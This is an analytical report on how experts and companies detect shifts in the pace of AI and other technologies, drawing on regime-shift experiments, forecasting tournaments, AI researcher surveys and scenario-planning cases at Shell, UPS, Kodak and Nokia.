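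Patents are published too late for most purposes. Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing. METR's time horizon would grow 32-fold in that time if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, its recent pace. Patents may still help with slower questions, such as which companies are building up control over chip designs.

Job advertisements show what employers do with AI, and new phrases in them could reveal new kinds of work early. Analysts should count employers instead of advertisements, since one recruiter can post the same text hundreds of times. The bigger weakness is that keyword searches miss a fall in hiring, which is how the gap for young American workers opened. Analysts therefore also need to count the vacancies in each occupation and compare them with earlier years.

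## Do expert judges notice shifts in time?

Someone has to judge whether any of the candidates a scan finds marks a lasting change. An analyst can calculate how often a CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm, but no formula gives that rate for a person. Psychologists have tested people on artificial shifts with a known right answer, and forecasting researchers have scored experts' old predictions against what happened.

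### Red balls and blue balls

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how people detect shifts using coloured balls. A computer drew balls from a mostly red bin and, before any draw, could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants saw only the colours and had to judge whether the switch had happened. They knew how different the bins were and the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%. The share of red balls was 60% in the red bin and 40% in the blue bin in the noisiest version, and 90% and 10% in the clearest.

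The right answer comes from the same Bayesian update applied earlier to the invented monthly readings, with q as the chance of a shift. After a blue ball, the last factor in that formula is d, the number of times likelier a blue ball is from the blue bin than from the red one. It is 1.5 in the noisiest version and 9 in the clearest. If the first ball is blue, q is 20% and d is 9, the probability of a shift is 69%. If q is 2% and d is 1.5, that probability is 3%, and it would take seven blue balls in a row to push it past 50%.

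In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago estimated the probability that a change had occurred after every ball, and were paid according to their accuracy. Where change was most likely and the evidence clearest, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but it raised it by 12. Where change was least likely and the evidence noisiest, it should have added 6 points but added 2. People underreacted in almost every setting, and the shortfall was largest where a blue ball should have raised their estimate most. For a second experiment with 32 students, Massey and Wu chose sequences that gave nearly the same correct probability in every setting, so that random error alone could not explain the results. The pattern remained, and people now overreacted in the settings where change was rare and the evidence noisy.

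In the third experiment, 50 students bet on the colour of the next ball. They changed their bets 42% more often than a perfect Bayesian would have. On average, they first bet on blue when the true probability of a switch was only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but 90% in the most changeable and precise one.

The 90% figure overstates their caution. In that setting, a single blue ball raises the probability from about 20% to at least 75%, so even a perfect judge would place the first blue bet when the probability was already well above 50%. Such jumps can't explain the 11% figure, because with noisy balls the probability rises in small steps.

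People attend to the signal in front of them and give too little weight to the process that produced it, a pattern Massey and Wu call system neglect. As a result, they underreact when change is likely and signals are precise, and overreact when change is rare and signals are noisy. Practice helped only in the first few rounds.

Observers of AI have a harder task because they must estimate q and d themselves. Still, the experiments suggest where they might err. The pace of AI has changed at least once since 2024, and a year of time horizon measurements is fairly precise evidence, so experts may respond to it too little. A single product launch or company leak is noisy evidence, and people may respond to it too much.

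### Pearl Harbor and hindsight

Massey and Wu also mention Xerox, which shifted resources to a new way of making chips that did not become dominant, and the bicycle maker Schwinn, which dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. They rightly warn readers to treat such stories with caution, since business books rarely cover companies that correctly ignored a fad.

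Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a missed warning. Before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one sent in September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of the harbour. In hindsight, this looks like planning for an air raid. But Japan was asking for information about other ports too, and most of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia. The navy's "war warning" of 27 November listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and had the aircraft parked close together so they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

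Wohlstetter concluded that before Pearl Harbor the Americans had plenty of relevant evidence, which she called "signals", and far more irrelevant evidence, which she called "noise". She stressed that the two were easy to tell apart only after the attack. Hawaii had also been on alert before, in June 1940 for example, without being attacked, and each false alarm made the next alert less believable.

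Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed in 1975 that people misremember how uncertain they were. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they had students estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall those estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given.

The only usable evidence of whether experts saw the AI speed-up coming is what they wrote at the time, not what they recall in 2026.

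### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity with 169 participants. They included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

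| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four surprises in the same direction are less damning than they look. They are closer to one surprise than to four, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong on all of them.

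The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So the forecasters did not consistently underrate technology. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than the typical member, but it did no better than that rule either. Such rules do well while trends hold, and most of the trends in these questions held.

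The tournament took place before the speed-up of 2024, so it is weak evidence about whether forecasters would have noticed one. It does show how low their forecasts were to begin with. Leading models have since scored so close to the maximum on MATH and MMLU that neither test can distinguish between them, and attention has moved to previously unsolved mathematics problems.

Forecasts were worse for long-standing open problems. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI did so 21 months later, in September 2026, when about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize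 Problems*). A computer checked the proof. Even researchers close to the problem were surprised. Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa supplied the method, told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

### Thirteen years in one year

The best-known sign of experts changing their minds comes from a repeated survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the organisers call high-level machine intelligence. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the year by which the combined answers gave it an even chance:

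| Survey | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2047 |

Researchers moved their forecast date by one year over six years, then by 13 years in the little more than a year between the last two surveys. ChatGPT appeared during that second interval.

Respondents' forecasts for concrete tasks moved much less than their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. Thirty-two questions, about tasks such as folding laundry or building a payment website, were identical in 2022 and 2023. On average the expected date came forward by one year, and for 11 of the 32 it moved later. Nearer dates have less room to move, but the change was also smaller as a share of the remaining wait. Allowing for the year that had passed, respondents cut the wait for high-level machine intelligence by about a third. For a task they had expected in 2030, a one-year change cuts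 the wait by a seventh.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is probably still real, because both surveys mixed the two wordings and even the 34-year forecast in 2023 was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

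The survey result doesn't seem to have been a response to a structural shift, since most estimates date the change of pace to 2024, after the survey. Researchers seem to have reacted to a product that made existing progress vivid, and they may also have been making up for several years of reacting too little. A survey held every year or two can't separate these explanations.

Surveys also reach readers late, so an observer who wants to know what researchers think today needs other sources. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still gave 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, which people had answered more than two years earlier. The next survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarises answers from 2024 as "uncertain, unsafe,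 and sooner than we thought".

### What the panel expected in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, made up of more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, and gives it new questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that round, the institute asked what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the round opened.

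The first two rows below are simple extrapolations from 1.5 hours on 20 April. One uses METR's old doubling time, and the other uses a slower version of the doubling time METR had published in January. Both assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

| Source | End of 2026 | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
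| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 matches the old pace almost exactly, but their forecast date for reaching eight hours is more than two years later than that pace implies. Some panellists may have doubted that METR could go on measuring, and others may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But the measurement for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May before the round closed, was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so nearly all the progress expected for the year had happened in under three weeks.

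This looks like the underreaction that Massey and Wu found. Todd, who also sits on the panel and had forecast six hours, reports often forecasting halfway between the two trends in early 2025 because it was unclear whether the faster one would last. Hedging this way is sensible, but it becomes an error when the forecaster keeps the same weights as evidence for one trend accumulates. Todd thinks this error lasted until late 2025.

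The panel's ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average went from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8.

The panel still put artificial general intelligence (AGI) far off, at 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster. These dates are hard to compare with the 2047 date from the researchers' survey, because the panel's question covers only non-physical work, asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and counts only futures in which they do so before 2100. Press reports give a very different impression. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a year. Journalists who look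 for people who have changed their minds will find them, while a median doesn't show them, so neither is a good measure of how far expert opinion has moved since May.

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though modestly, since what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. This ranking partly reflects the period, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well when progress is fast, even without skill at noticing change. The forecasters who expected no large effect on output or employment by now, including Todd, were right.

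### Two walls that were not there

Underreaction is only half of the record. Twice in a year, many commentators reported that AI progress had stalled.

The first warning came in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic as well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long argued for larger models, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) had levelled off.

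This was decent evidence from people close to the work, and it seems to have been right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, an expensive model that did worse than smaller reasoning models on mathematics and code. The mistake was to infer from a slowdown in pre-training that AI progress as a whole was slowing. On 20 December 2024, about six weeks after the first report, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. By the later estimates, progress since spring had been nearly twice as fast as before.

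A careful reader could have avoided the mistake at the time. OpenAI's o1-preview had been public since September, and the Reuters article itself described companies turning to the techniques behind that model.

The second alarm followed the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and rested on weaker evidence. OpenAI had set very high expectations. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose which version of the model answered made GPT-5 seem less able than it was, and users were angry at losing older models they liked. Within a week, *The New Yorker* ran an essay by Cal Newport that asked whether AI might not get much better than this.

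METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 137 minutes, 1.5 times that of o3, which was released less than four months earlier. That increase implies a doubling time of a little over six months, close to the earlier pace, so progress had not plateaued. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of about five minutes. Anyone who switched directly from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen a gain of more than 25-fold, but people who had used o1 and o3 in between had already seen most of it. By the end of November, Opus 4.5 had more than doubled GPT-5's figure.

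Suppose an observer thought there was a 5% chance that AI progress had recently stalled, and that a disappointing launch was twice as likely if it had stalled as if it hadn't. Such a launch should raise the observer's estimate to just under 10%. Many commentators became much more confident of a stall than that after a single product, which is the overreaction one would expect to a noisy signal about a rare event.

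Some doubts about current methods have not been refuted. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That claim is about the eventual limits of these approaches, so higher benchmark scores in the meantime are only indirect evidence against it. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, made a more specific claim. According to Todd, he called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", a judgement that held up for about 14 months.

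### Forecasts on paper

Neither alarm included a number, so there was no agreed point at which either would have been proved wrong. Ge and colleagues' dated sigmoid was more useful than both because readers could check it.

When forecasters commit to predictions, others can check how accurate they were. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results at the end of the year.

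| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
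| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some respondents had already seen higher scores on three of these tests. The group's forecasts were close on several benchmarks but far too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

A written forecast also lets an observer work out why it missed. Revenue came in at 1.9 times the forecast, and in proportional terms roughly half of that gap came from an out-of-date starting point. The forecast started from $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the forecast's implied 3.4-fold growth to the correct starting point gives about $22 billion. The other half of the gap came from revenue growing 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold, and only that half is evidence about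 the trend.

A forecast with a range gives a rough test of whether a miss matters. Todd made five formal forecasts, and two results fell outside the stated range. If those were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two about 26% of the time, so the misses are weak evidence of anything, though both were on the slow side. Twelve misses in 30 forecasts, the same proportion, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to repeat the exercise, because its organisers found it useful to record their forecasts for 2025.

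The wording of a question also affects whether forecasts register a shift. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, and the median answer for 2030 was about 20%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he answered just 2% for 2027. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. The institute took seven years to recognise the only solution it had accepted. Mayland's 2% will therefore almost certainly score as an excellent forecast, even though the Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September 2026. Todd, who had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, calls that estimate "woefully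 off". A question about the first computer-checked proof would have registered the change on the day it happened.

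## What did corporate scenario planning get right and wrong?

Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of the future and ask managers how their plans would fare in each, whereas forecasters say what will probably happen and can be scored on it. Scenario planning became famous through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which is said to have foreseen the 1973 oil crisis, the event that prompted Ansoff's work on weak signals. Shell's planners did much of what the story claims, but the evidence that Shell profited from it is weaker.

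### Rain in the mountains

From 1965, Shell used a worldwide planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Within a few years, internal studies looking ahead to the year 2000 suggested that oil demand could not keep growing as it had. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look 15 years ahead. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, used the exercise to try out scenarios.

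Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalled the first attempt as unhelpful. The French team combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, into four futures. Managers learned only about uncertainties they already recognized.

Wack's remedy was to look for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and towns further downstream some days later. Similarly, chips already sold and data centres already under construction largely determine how much computing power AI will have a year from now.

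For oil, the planners found these:

- Oil imports were about to grow much faster. American oil production had peaked, price controls held back natural gas, nuclear plants were late, and Japan's oil demand was rising by about 20% a year.
- Only the Middle East could supply the extra oil, and there would soon be almost no spare capacity anywhere else.
- The producers had reasons to refuse. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so oil left in the ground was worth more than money in the bank. Iran needed the money, but its reserves would start to shrink, which made higher prices more attractive than higher output. Indonesia had a large population and a great need for funds, but too little oil.

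A supply squeeze therefore looked close to certain. Its date, the size of the price rise and the reaction of governments remained open.

### Three rounds of scenarios

Shell's managers first saw scenarios in 1971, before the planners had finished this analysis. One of the four scenarios continued existing trends, one tripled the tax that producing countries took, one halved economic growth, and one shifted demand to coal and nuclear power. They were plausible and internally consistent, but nobody used them.

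Wack's explanation was that the scenarios listed uncertainties without giving managers any way to judge them. They were used to risk and regularly decided whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on drilling, but there they had geological theory and comparable sites to go on.

The second round, in September 1972, used the study of producers and consumers. It also attacked what managers already believed.

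| Scenario | What would happen |
|---|---|
| A1 | Supply is disrupted in 1975, and private companies deal with it |
| A2 | Supply is disrupted in 1975, and governments step in |
| A3 | Supply is disrupted in 1975, and nobody solves the problem |
| B1 | Ten years of low growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Everyone behaves sensibly, and the world muddles through |
| B3 | Three "miracles" provide enough oil |

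The planners didn't believe in the B scenarios. B3 described what had to be true for Shell's existing plans to work. Producers had to pump oil as fast as their customers wished, no war or accident could interrupt supply, since there would be no spare capacity, and explorers had to find enough oil in every promising region at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each region. If there had been five regions with independent chances, the chance of success in all of them would have been about 0.2%.

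This round got the attention of top management, who extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger companies and decided to warn governments. But Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on it. He concluded that planners had been trying to write a good document when they needed to change managers' picture of the world. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* quotes him as saying that scenarios would otherwise be "like water on a stone". In a second 1985 article, Wack recalled telling a well-known futurist that a set of six scenarios was beautifully written but impenetrable. Shell's 1972 set had also contained six, which Wack later thought far too many.

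In the third round, in 1973, the planners treated the disruption as certain. They added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by 5 and 15 years, so that managers could measure how much they would regret preparing too early. They also told each group of managers what the change meant for its work. Exploration managers would lose most of their concessions, and refiners would be in a slow-growing industry where demand would no longer make up for overbuilding. In October the Arab oil embargo began, and the price of crude rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within months. Wack admits that the embargo convinced the managers who still had doubts.

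### How much did Shell gain?

Shell's planners were right about the direction of the shift but less accurate about its timing and size. They had expected the disruption in 1975. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15. He claims to have privately suggested $10 to $12. This should be treated with caution, because he is recalling it fifty years later and has a stake in it.

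The third round is also hard to date. Wack compared the coming turbulence to "the rapids" a canoeist approaches, and places this image in the 1973 scenarios. According to Jefferson, a colleague coined the term for the planning book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005), two of whose three authors worked for Shell, also dates it to 1974. The ideas may well have been older than the label. Even so, *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) places the last scenarios of 1973 about nine months after January's, which would have left managers weeks at most to act on them before the embargo.

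Other companies also saw the crisis coming, and Turnbull (2022) notes in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* that they too warned governments of shortages. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, both former Shell employees, interviewed almost every surviving member of the scenario operation and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than its rivals.

The claimed decisions vary in quality as evidence:

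- **Refineries.** Shell (2013) claims to have gained billions by selling refineries or not replacing them after the 1973 scenarios. This fits Wack's warning to refiners. It also fits Jefferson's memory that the scenario team mostly cooled down enthusiasm for heavy investment, for instance by persuading the chemicals division in 1975 that rising orders only reflected customers refilling their stocks. Nobody can check the amount, because it depends on what Shell would have built otherwise.
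- **Gas in Brunei.** Some accounts credit the scenarios with Shell's early move into gas, because a large plant opened in Brunei in 1972. A plant that opened that year must have been ordered before the scenarios existed.
- **Oil stocks in 1981.** The introduction to Wack's article says that Shell sold its surplus oil before prices fell, while competitors were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war. This is better evidence, because the competitors faced the same news at the same time.
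- **Nuclear power.** The 1971 scenarios drew attention to coal and nuclear energy, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf's reactor business. Gulf bought it back in 1981, after Shell had concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably. The scenarios had been right that oil would become scarce and expensive, but Shell lost money on the part about what would replace it.

By sales, Shell was already second among the seven big oil companies before 1973. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, gave the popular version, in which the company rose to second place from being one of the smaller of the seven.

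Historians disagree about whether the scenarios mattered. Bretton Fosbrook has argued that they belong more to business-school teaching than to business history. Turnbull, who studied Wack's papers, replies that they did influence the company, and perhaps the British government. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, stresses their value as persuasion, because they let Shell present itself to governments and the public as the responsible manager of an uncertain oil market when producing countries were demanding control of their oil. The scenarios could have both influenced decisions and served as publicity. They probably made Shell somewhat quicker to stop expanding, but they probably explain only a small part of its later success.

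### Russia: half right by design

Riccardo Vecchiato offers a more modest defence of scenario planning in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (2019). He used company documents and 26 interviews to follow Shell's venture on the Russian island of Sakhalin from 1994 to 2016. He argues that scenarios can help managers respond to events they did not predict, because they have already thought about what such events would mean.

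In the early 2000s Shell's scenarios considered whether oil would stay dominant or gas would overtake it, and whether the new Putin government would welcome foreign investors or try to control Russia's energy. They did not predict that Gazprom, the state gas company, would get a monopoly on exports, that the government would arrest the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, or that in 2006 it would suspend the environmental licences for Shell's pipelines. But managers who had already considered an interventionist government quickly understood what was happening. In December 2006 Shell and its Japanese partners sold Gazprom just over half of their project for $7.45 billion, the government restored the licences, and exports began in 2009. ExxonMobil, which ran a neighbouring project, refused Gazprom's terms and was still arguing about its gas in 2017.

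The argument has two problems. First, when scenarios come in opposite pairs, one of each pair will look right whatever happens. The scenarios helped only if managers moved to the right one sooner than they would have without the scenarios, and a single company's experience isn't enough to establish that. Second, the two projects differed. By energy content, about three quarters of Shell's reserves on Sakhalin were gas, compared with a little over half of ExxonMobil's, so Shell had more reason to secure a route for its gas.

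A senior manager told Vecchiato that Shell's scenarios of the early 1990s had strengthened the belief that Russia's liberalisation was irreversible. Shell entered the country on the strength of such beliefs and later had to halve its 55% stake to stay. Its partnership with a state company had protected it from the Russian government, but days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Shell announced that it would leave. It wrote off $3.9 billion on its Russian business that quarter, and ExxonMobil wrote off $3.4 billion.

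### UPS and the corner shop

The delivery company UPS ran its first scenario exercise in 1997, looking ahead to 2007. One scenario, "Brave New World", described a deregulated global market in which consumers used new technology to buy directly from sellers. The signal was early online shopping, then a tiny share of sales. UPS mostly served businesses, so a move to home delivery would have brought it new customers but few places to meet them.

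In 2001 UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of franchised shops that packed and posted parcels, for about $190 million. Two years later it renamed some 3,000 American branches The UPS Store. A Harvard Business School case study by David Garvin and Lynne Levesque links the purchase to the company's scenario exercise, and the decision fits the scenario more closely than any at Shell.

But UPS had owned a minority stake in the chain since 1990, so the exercise can't have introduced it to the idea. The price was low because the seller was bankrupt, and UPS had recently raised billions by selling shares to the public. FedEx, its main competitor, reached a similar conclusion about shops and agreed to buy the copy-shop chain Kinko's for $2.4 billion in 2003. In 2008 it wrote off $891 million, mostly on that purchase. Both companies saw the shift, but UPS did better, perhaps because it bought cheaply.

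### Not seeing

Shell's misses after 1973 are well documented, largely because its own staff recorded them. Cornelius and colleagues write that the scenarios underestimated the importance of China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism, among other developments.

The backlash is the most instructive of these. Shell's two scenarios in 1992 were "New Frontiers", in which the world embraced free markets, and "Barricades", in which it resisted them. By 1995 the planners thought the question settled, so they dropped "Barricades" and built both new scenarios on the assumption that liberalisation would win. They kept that assumption in 1998. In late 1999 violent protests disrupted the world trade talks in Seattle, and the planners had to ask whether they had been wrong. The signals had come from trade unions and environmental campaigners, among others. Three years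 of evidence for the assumption had made the planners confident enough to stop looking for evidence against it. Nobody has estimated the financial loss from this miss, but by dropping "Barricades" the planners gave up an early warning they had already written.

Relying on a computer model also led Shell to overlook important changes. In 2007 its scenario team built a detailed simulation of the world energy market. Wilkinson and Kupers report that at least three major later events did not fit the model, including the American shale gas boom. Small American producers had shown by the late 1990s that they could extract this gas cheaply. Large models are hard to change and people tend to trust their calculations, so users can overlook whatever the model leaves out. Shell bought its way into American shale in 2010 with a $4.7 billion acquisition, and in 2013 it wrote off about $2 billion on shale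 in North America. Some of that loss came from disappointing wells, which a better model might not have prevented. The model also helped Shell. The team had already used it to study a deep recession, so it could give executives scenarios within days of the Lehman Brothers collapse in 2008.

### Not believing

In March 1976, after reports of unrest in the Iranian oil city of Abadan and of violent measures against it, Jefferson came to think that opposition to the Shah would eventually overthrow him. Only one member of the scenario team agreed. Jefferson says the team's two most senior planners, Wack and Ted Newland, were optimists by temperament and didn't take the risk seriously. A scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. The Shah fled in January 1979, and oil prices more than doubled over the next two years. Jefferson gives no figure for the cost to Shell,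 but says Wack and Newland also prepared too late for the price collapse that followed.

Shell's planning team had reason to reject the idea in 1976. Jefferson calls it a hunch, and a team that acted on every hunch would raise many false alarms. American intelligence, with far more information, concluded in August 1978 that Iran was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation. The team's mistake was to leave the idea untested for two years. It had taught Shell to question its assumptions but found its own just as hard to give up. It could have written down what further unrest would count as evidence and checked for it.

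The best-known example of a failure of belief is poorly sourced. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told the American telephone company AT&T that there would be only about 900,000 mobile phones in 2000. Early phones were heavy and expensive, with short-lived batteries and patchy coverage. AT&T supposedly stayed out of the market as a result, and in 1994 it paid $11.5 billion for McCaw Cellular to get back in. *The Economist* described the forecast in 1999 as covering the whole world, while other versions apply it only to the United States, which had more than 100 million subscribers by the end of 2000. The original study isn't public. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 also gave its local mobile licences to the new regional companies, so the forecast was at most part of the reason for its absence. The story illustrates the mistake of judging a technology by its first version,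 but it is poor evidence of how AT&T made its decision.

### Not acting

strategy+business, a management magazine, observes that most companies that create scenarios struggle to turn them into decisions. Kodak had an even more specific warning than a scenario. One of its engineers, Steve Sasson, had built a digital camera in 1975. After Sony showed an electronic camera without film in 1981, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, studied whether the technology could replace film. According to Barabba's later account, which the consultant Chunka Mui made widely known, the study compared costs, picture quality and the equipment needed to view and print the images. It concluded that digital photography could replace film but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

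Kodak's managers used the time mainly to improve film, which earned very high margins. In the 1990s they spent over $500 million on Advantix, a system that let people preview their pictures on a screen but still recorded them on film. When Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012, it had about 17,000 employees, down from about 145,000 in 1988.

Kodak only partly ignored its own research, contrary to the usual account. It spent billions on digital imaging, and in 2005 it was the leading seller of digital cameras in the United States. Willy Shih, who ran its consumer digital business, has argued that the deeper problem was economic. Film was hard to make, which kept competitors out, whereas anyone could build a digital camera from standard parts. Kodak could therefore win the new market and still lose most of its profit. The study was also early. Film sales peaked around 2000,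 almost twenty years later, so a manager who had abandoned film in 1991 would have given up nearly a decade of high profits. The better option was to use those profits to move into other businesses. Fujifilm did this by applying its knowledge of chemicals and coatings to materials for flat screens, and it survived.

### Did Nokia see or not?

Nokia sold about 40% of the world's mobile phones in 2008, but by 2013 it was selling its phone business to Microsoft for about €5.4 billion. Two studies explain the collapse differently.

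Vecchiato's *Strategic Planning and Organizational Flexibility in Turbulent Environments* compares Nokia with Shell and classes Nokia as a company that looked carefully but foresaw the wrong future. From 2001 Nokia scanned the whole information technology industry every year and narrowed the results to about ten topics, which in the early 2000s included social networks and free communication. It correctly predicted that phones would absorb cameras, music players and the internet, and it launched its Nseries smartphones in 2005, two years before the iPhone. But it had committed to its own operating system, Symbian, and did not foresee that computer companies would become its main rivals. Symbian's share of smartphones fell from 52% in 2008 to 32.6% at the end of 2010, by which time Google's Android had almost 30%. Samsung, which had made no such prediction, tried several operating systems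 at once and then concentrated on the one that was growing fastest.

Timo Vuori and Quy Huy argued in 2016 that fear kept Nokia from using what its own people knew. They interviewed 76 managers, engineers and outside experts about the period from 2005 to 2010. Top managers feared competitors and pressed for quick results. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, so they kept quiet about Symbian's weaknesses or promised more than they could deliver. As a result, top managers overestimated the software and spent too little on a replacement. In Ansoff's terms, the power filter kept the signal from reaching top managers.

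Vecchiato's explanation best fits the period before Apple unveiled the iPhone in January 2007. After that, Nokia must have known about the new competitor, yet it kept Symbian as its main smartphone system until early 2011. Vuori and Huy's explanation fits those four years better, although people who lived through a collapse may remember more fear and private doubt than they felt at the time.

Vecchiato concludes from the two companies that scenarios work when managers know who their competitors, suppliers and customers will be, as in oil, and are unsure only how they will behave. When the players themselves may change, a detailed prediction can lock a company into one strategy. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and Shell's trouble with shale, where small newcomers changed the market, suggests that the players in oil were less fixed than they seemed. The rule is still a useful caution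 for AI, where chip suppliers also build models and competitors rent computing power from one another.

### Stories chosen for their endings

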